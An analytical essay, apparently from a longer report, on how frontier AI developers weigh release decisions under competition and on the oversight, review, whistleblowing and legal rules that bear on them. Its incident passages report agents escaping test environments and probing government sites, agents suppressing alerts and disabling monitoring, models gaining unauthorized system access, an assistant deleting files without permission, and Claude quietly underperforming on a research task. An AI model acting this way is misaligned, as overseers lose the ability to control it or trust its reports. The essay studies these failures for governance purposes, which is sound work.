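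In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. An employee said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later it published an updated risk framework, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions the reports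 as background. OpenAI said in its announcement of the framework that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated evaluations that could keep up.

This reply is partly convincing. Suppose a team has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular fault in each week of testing. Over eight weeks, its chance of finding the fault is 83 percent. If automation makes each week worth four, its chance in one week rises to 59 percent, which is still lower than in eight weeks of the old method. Automation also speeds up only the search for faults that somebody has already thought to test for, whereas testers who explore a model for two months may discover dangers that nobody had thought of.

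Public information about testing times in 2026 is sparse. OpenAI announced on August 7 that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, after evaluations "over the past few days", and released the model in September. At least 25 days passed between the first alarming results and the release, but this doesn't show how much of that time went into testing. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after releasing Astra. That schedule leaves little time to test each model unless the testing overlaps. However, OpenAI cancelled the GPT-6.1 Astra launch, so having a planned date didn't commit it to releasing the model.

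Developers could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing when testers first received a model, how long they had to test it, and whether customers later got the same version. Outsiders could then see a decline in testing time even if each cut seemed reasonable.

### How rivals move the threshold

Competition can also change the threshold itself. The 4.8 percent threshold came from a loss of 5 for a false alarm and 100 for a miss. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar product, and customers who leave during a delay may not return. If this raises the loss from a false alarm to 20, the threshold becomes 20/120, or 16.7 percent. The developer would now release a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

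For the public, competition may have the opposite effect. If customers can use a rival's product, they lose less from the delay. If the public's loss from a false alarm falls from 5 to 2, its threshold falls to 2/102, or 2 percent. The company and the public originally agreed on a threshold of 4.8 percent, but they now disagree about every model whose estimated risk is between 2 and 16.7 percent. An executive who says that delay now causes larger losses should therefore specify whether the company or the public bears them.

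A rival's release may also reduce the harm from a miss, because attackers who can already use one dangerous model gain less from a second. If a miss then causes a loss of 30 instead of 100, even a developer that loses only 5 from a delay has a threshold of 14.3 percent. This reasoning is sound for some kinds of misuse, but much weaker for models that might escape control, because each such model can do damage of its own.

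Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Whether the comparison fits depends on the size of the losses involved. Suppose two developers each have a model with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it carries an expected loss of 10. Delay causes a loss of 5 if the rival also waits and 20 if it doesn't, but only if the model was acceptable. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 4.5 if the rival waits and 18 if it releases. Each developer does best to wait if it trusts the other to wait, and to release if it doesn't. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, and reliable information about the rival could be enough to get both to wait.

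If releasing alone also wins customers worth 8, a developer that releases while its rival waits has a net loss of only 2, which is better than 4.5. Each developer then does best to release, whatever the other does, and both end up losing 10 instead of 4.5. Information will not solve this version of the problem. Each developer would gain by breaking an agreement to wait, so they would need penalties or a law to enforce it.

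Some people in the industry have asked for at least the first kind of help. In August, Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but pacing needed to be predictable and verifiable across all frontier developers.

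### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to reduce the safeguards it requires in a risk area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

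Critics objected when the clause appeared in April 2025. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune it was a sign that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said a race to the bottom was speeding up.

The conditions would stop one kind of race to the bottom, because if two developers both followed this clause, neither could reduce its safeguards to the other's level. The danger comes from a third developer that follows no such rule. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a careless rival's stop 50 percent. Safeguards that stop 60 percent would still be "more protective" than the rival's. Only the condition about overall risk would rule them out, and OpenAI judges whether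 an increase is meaningful. Several developers could also each make an increase too small to count as meaningful and together add a substantial risk.

Another passage in version 2, which has attracted less attention, includes the baseline risk from other companies' models among the factors the Safety Advisory Group considers when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This passage doesn't require a public announcement, so rivals' behaviour could influence an ordinary recommendation without OpenAI ever using the clause. If the group had to record its conclusion both with and without the rivals' models, the record would show how much difference they made.

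### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its earlier commitment to pause training and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, which the old policy had presented as Anthropic's own future obligation.

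Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments or other companies to act, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for later models might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible".

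The central argument, as Williams and Freund summarize it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is about collective action: the risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic paused while others continued, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. The pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

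The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would replace it, and every developer can believe that about itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race by taking part in it. Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that others have to match, but he points out that a company can set an example from second place. If so, falling slightly behind would harm Anthropic less than it assumes.

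Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks such a promise will face public scrutiny, while a report that admits a high risk and defends the release anyway probably won't get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic in dropping the commitment without adopting the new reports that accompany the change. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation.

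Williams and Freund nevertheless ended up with a fairly positive view of version 3.0. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep, and they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old commitment also already had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy broadened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

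Both versions of the policy allow for rivals' behaviour, but the default changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The new default therefore leaves safeguards weaker than the old one did when nobody is sure how well a rival protects its models. This uncertainty will be common, because developers rarely know much about each other's security.

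### Telling learning from drift

Safety frameworks should change as developers learn, so a weaker rule is not always a sign of drift. It helps to know whether the company changed the rule before or after compliance became burdensome. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, told Fortune in 2025 that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their systems got closer to posing it.

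By this test, the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It revised its policy before reaching the levels that would have required the most difficult safeguards, kept the protections it already had, and explained its reasons. But it also removed a threshold that its models were close to, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The old policy required the company to make a positive case that it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 replaced this with a single, more demanding threshold based on the speed of AI progress, and only recommends such a case for the industry. In the same month, Anthropic was relying on its survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, so the old requirement might very soon have applied and been difficult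 to meet.

The timing of a change can also be misleading. When OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of the changes it had already made were stricter, although the announcement looked like drift because it came after Astra had made the existing version burdensome. And a company sometimes learns that a rule is unworkable only by trying to follow it. It therefore helps to ask what kind of evidence led to the change. A company has a reason to relax a rule if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. The burden of following the rule is a reason only if the company underestimated it when choosing the rule, in which case it should say so.

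A developer could prevent the most suspicious cases by applying stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models whose training had not yet begun. Executives could still correct a bad rule, but they could not loosen one to rescue a launch that was already scheduled.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily despite competition and deadlines. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had come at great cost and delayed frontier research. According to Forlini, this was the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

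OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. By then OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause could mean that the August safeguards were inadequate, that OpenAI had become quicker to notice problems and stop, or both.

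Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's slowdown in November did not follow an incident or alarming test results, so it is better evidence that a developer can hold to a standard under pressure. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and if the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead.

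But the delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In a model from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, the delay pushes back their arrival by a median of only 2 to 3 days because other research continues in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. This could have a larger effect, because the wait applies to every such model. Lifland estimates that if it continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about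 two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The estimates are 37 days for the 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both depend on the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

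These figures measure only how much later dangerous abilities would arrive. Six weeks could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what the company changes.

Amodei said that Anthropic could extend its six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This makes the restart depend on progress as well as a date, but it doesn't specify how much progress is enough. By January, the computers will be ready and rivals will have had six more weeks, so staff who want to wait longer may have to prove that training is unsafe. Anthropic could avoid this by writing down beforehand which security and alignment results it needs, and by continuing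 to wait if the evidence is inconclusive.

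## Independent review, protected reporting and legal duties

In January, Anthropic's executives will decide for themselves whether the company's security and alignment work justifies resuming training. Banks face a similar problem when traders judge the risks of their own trades, and many use the three lines model to address it. The first line is the staff who do the risky work and manage its risks. The second is specialists who set rules for managing those risks and challenge the first line's judgements. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of management. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggested how AI companies could adopt the model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), and made a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

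### The three lines in one release

For the coding assistant that deleted files without permission in 3 of 200 simulated jobs, the first line of defense is the research and product teams that built and tested it. They can find faults in the assistant itself, and they are the most likely to recognize a false alarm because they know how the simulation works. They want to launch the product, so they aren't independent, and nobody expects them to be.

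A safety team in the second line would define "permission", set the number of jobs and perhaps rerun the three failures. It can catch misses caused by the first line's optimism or lenient grading. It becomes less independent if it reports to the executive responsible for the launch or has to judge safeguards it designed. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did second-line work when it reviewed the pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

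An internal auditor would check the developer's safeguards rather than judge the assistant itself. The auditor might take ten past releases and ask for proof that the required tests took place, that the monitors were running and that testers' doubts reached the executives. This can catch problems that are repeatedly missed because a safeguard does not work the way its owners believe.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. About 50,000 people, most of them vetted by outside vendors, had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse, but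 its February Risk Report did not cover these platforms. An auditor could have found the gap by listing every route to the models and sending a test request that the filters should block through each one.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it helps only if the auditors can recognize bad practices. The last problem is probably the hardest for a frontier developer. Few auditors can tell whether a test for deception is any good, and those who ask the safety team to explain it may adopt the team's view.

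In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the "three lines of defence" model had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities were blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI developer could avoid part of this problem by allowing only the board to dismiss the chief auditor or set their budget.

### How Anthropic's outside reviews work

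Outside reviewers may still depend on the company for work and access, even though they don't depend on its chief executive for a salary. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy includes rules meant to limit this dependence. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. A team that relies entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation would not qualify. The reviewing organization, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial stake in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

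Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. It can also request a public or private review of all or part of a Risk Report. Without such a request, Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits something important. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic stated that the company had crossed the threshold but that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not, so it is unclear whether the duty applies yet. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review. It had not yet used this power when Anthropic published its August Risk Report, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), urged it to do so next time.

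Reviewers in a full review see almost everything in the report, because Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. But it can divide the report among several reviewers, so perhaps no single person outside the company will see the whole report. Reviewers comment on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

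The review comes late, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If Anthropic publishes the report on the day the board receives it, the comments could arrive 37 days later and concern the company's models as they were up to 67 days before the comments. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

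Reviewers cannot stop a release or a training run. Their influence depends on whether executives, directors, employees or the public care about what they publish. A veto would give them more power to prevent missed risks, but a company might then look harder for reviewers who are likely to agree with it.

### METR's review of the February report

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is a useful test of how much influence reviewers gain by publishing. METR began the review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and published in May. Customers were using Claude Opus 4.6, the main model under review, throughout this period.

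Several of METR's objections concerned the survey of 16 staff members. Its broader objection was that Anthropic had tried to rule out the wrong thing. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress enormously without doing so. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the overall direction. By autumn, the main dispute was about acceleration. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other sciences, but it wanted an argument for this, and the report gave none.

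Anthropic was expected to disclose the missing survey answer and restore the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools in the key question. METR published a second version of its review that dropped its objections on these two points. It kept its larger objections and its view that the evidence in the report could not support a finding of very low risk. METR would probably have disagreed with that finding if it had relied on the report alone.

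The review therefore improved the record but did not change any known decision about Opus 4.6. That is reasonable, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. But Anthropic could have reached the same finding on the same evidence about a more dangerous model, and a review on this timetable would have come after that model's release.

METR also had less editorial freedom than Anthropic now promises reviewers in its policy. Anthropic could redact sensitive information, although it made no redactions, and could veto publication. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because reviewers may soften a criticism to get the rest published. But METR was free to tell people it was reviewing the report, so its failure to publish would have been conspicuous. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported more editorial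 independence and more direct access to private information than in earlier outside evaluations.

### Independent reviewers and independent evidence

An independent reviewer may still see only what the developer has collected. For its 2025 pilot review, METR worked from Anthropic's drafts and other materials, and from private evidence it obtained in writing and in conversation. In 2026, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five survey respondents, so it could not check for itself whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer.

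A reviewer's access to information can matter more than independence from the company. Suppose the files a developer gives an independent reviewer contain signs of danger for 70 percent of dangerous models. A reviewer who notices those signs 80 percent of the time catches 56 percent of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.8), and even a perfect reviewer could catch only 70 percent from those files. A reviewer with closer ties to the company who notices the signs only 70 percent of the time, but whose wider access reveals them for 95 percent of dangerous models, catches 66.5 percent (0.95 × 0.7).

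METR partly avoided this limit because it had independent evidence from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from the public's experience with the model. For an unreleased model, there would be no public experience, and the reviewer's own tests would require access that the developer controls.

An outside review can also improve the developer's own evidence. On July 30, 2026, after searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked in a follow-up letter whether Anthropic could now affirm that these were the only incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

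Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records, and the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, staff noticed the missing set while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Preparing transcripts for METR had helped to expose the error before METR read the missing ones.

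### AI systems that judge AI systems

Anthropic warns that by the time AI can automate research, it may also do much of the analysis that developers use to judge its safety. If such systems are also good at deceiving people and hiding evidence, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful study of whether the systems have manipulated the key evidence. This warning is part of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't.

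AI already does some of this analysis. For the August Risk Report, Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Claude noted that it was itself a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and found the draft candid overall, but made three criticisms. First, one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. Second, a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data. Third, Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address the first two in more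 detail.

Few human reviewers could read that much material in a month, but Claude was not independent of the company or the models under review. If Anthropic's training had given its models a shared blind spot, or a shared reason to conceal something, Claude's review might have the same fault as the evidence. Claude did criticize some of what it reviewed, but that doesn't prove it reported the worst thing it found.

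An AI system can also distort safety work without lying. In one experiment, Anthropic wanted Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Mowshowitz notes that staff discovered this only three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. Claude may have had an understandable objection to the task, but researchers who did not know about it could have concluded that worse methods did not exist.

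Monitoring is also vulnerable. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

A final check by a person can still fail. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false alarms. The environments then stayed in use longer than they should have.

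People checking an AI system's work also need to look for what it missed. After the filter failure, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the contractors' conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests. Because they read only flagged conversations, they could identify false alarms but not high-risk conversations that Sonnet had missed.

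Reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges would help only a little. If staff read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), or 133,000 out of 133 million. Staff could better estimate how many Sonnet misses by adding 100 conversations already known to be harmful. For the most important questions, the developer could also use another company's model and keep the original logs where none of its own models can change them.

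### Reporting outside the chain of command

Reviewers are more likely to find a problem if someone inside the company tells them where to look. OpenAI had made this difficult even for people who had left. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke publicly about the test of Bing in India, refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

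Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. But even an unenforced threat can silence people, and former employees are among the few outsiders who know how a developer really makes its decisions.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibit risk-related criticism, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. They argued that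 ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published later that year, includes an anonymous hotline. Anthropic now promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage anyone from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Its staff can anonymously report possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, including unfounded ones. Since February 2026, according to Anthropic, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation,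 which could help people who are uneasy but not ready to accuse anyone.

These channels are better suited to reporting policy violations than to reporting risks that arise when no policy is broken. A tester who thinks the company followed every rule and still reached a dangerous conclusion has no violation to report. OpenAI's hands-on testers in the GPT-4o case were in roughly that position.

There is little public information about how often staff at either company use these channels or what happens afterwards. A low number of reports would not prove that there were few problems, so it would be more useful to know how many reports the company confirmed, how long it took, and whether the people who made them still work there. In one success, an outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude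 Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning that Mythos Preview was exposed, but the route had been open for several weeks.

### What the law requires

Three laws now make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, as JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice.

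| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summarize the risks of internal use, usually every three months | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents. Under the code, write a framework and submit a report on each model |
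| Who receives the information | The public; for incidents and internal use, the state's Office of Emergency Services | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office, and sometimes national authorities |
| Protection for staff | No retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous channel | None specific to the act; the state's general whistleblower law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026 |
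| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |

SB 53 affects the decision process mainly by making large developers describe it. In their frameworks, they must explain how they review risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, how they use outside assessors, and how they make sure that staff follow the framework. Developers still choose the standard of evidence and who decides. But they can be fined for not following a framework they have published, so a careful lawyer might recommend promising less.

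The European code is more specific about how developers should be organized. It calls for them to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, supporting and monitoring that work, assuring that it is adequate, and overseeing all of it at board level. This is close to the three lines model with a board above it. The code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

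None of these laws requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. But the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, which could cost a developer far more than an American fine.

SB 53's definitions leave gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. It is therefore debatable whether the break-in at Hugging Face qualified. The special protection for staff also covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks. A product engineer who notices a danger, or a contractor on Anthropic's feedback platforms, would have to rely on more general laws.

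### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The reported claims rest on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older and broader than SB 53. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

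According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It said it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The gap between 80 and 27 might be smaller than it seems if the two counts use different definitions of losing control. An outside reviewer with access to the full list could check whether they do.

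The fines may matter less than the rest of the case. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000, though it could count them differently. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it works. Before any trial, the state could demand internal records showing who approved the tests and what they had been told.

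### Whether disclosure makes staff write less down

That last possibility worries people who want developers to keep candid records. If a written warning such as "this could escape" may end up in court or in a newspaper, a tester may prefer to give it orally. Managers may ask lawyers to attend sensitive meetings to try to keep the discussion confidential. Executives would then have less evidence, so a law meant to reduce misses could increase them.

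The California case gives this objection some support. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that its agents could disable monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published less, the complaint might not have included those passages.

But even if staff write everything down, secrecy prevents outsiders from pressing the company to fix what it finds. Suppose a developer has 100 serious problems. Without disclosure, staff record 80 and the company fixes 60 percent of those, or 48. With disclosure, staff record only 60, but outside pressure raises the share that the company fixes to 90 percent, or 54. At that rate, disclosure leads to more fixes as long as staff record at least 54 problems. Nobody has measured these figures at a frontier developer, and the answer could easily differ between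 companies.

The law can also reduce the temptation to stay silent, because omitting a compulsory report is itself a violation. One of Bonta's main complaints is that OpenAI disclosed too little, and publishing even less would have strengthened that complaint.

Aviation has a more precise solution. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually won't penalize it. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and investigators can still use other evidence, such as radar data.

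A similar rule for AI developers could prevent courts from treating a concern or speculation that a tester promptly reports as an admission of fault, while leaving the model's logs, the test results and the signed approvals open to investigators. Test results would need to stay open even when copied into a confidential warning, because otherwise staff would soon use these warnings to shield results from investigators.
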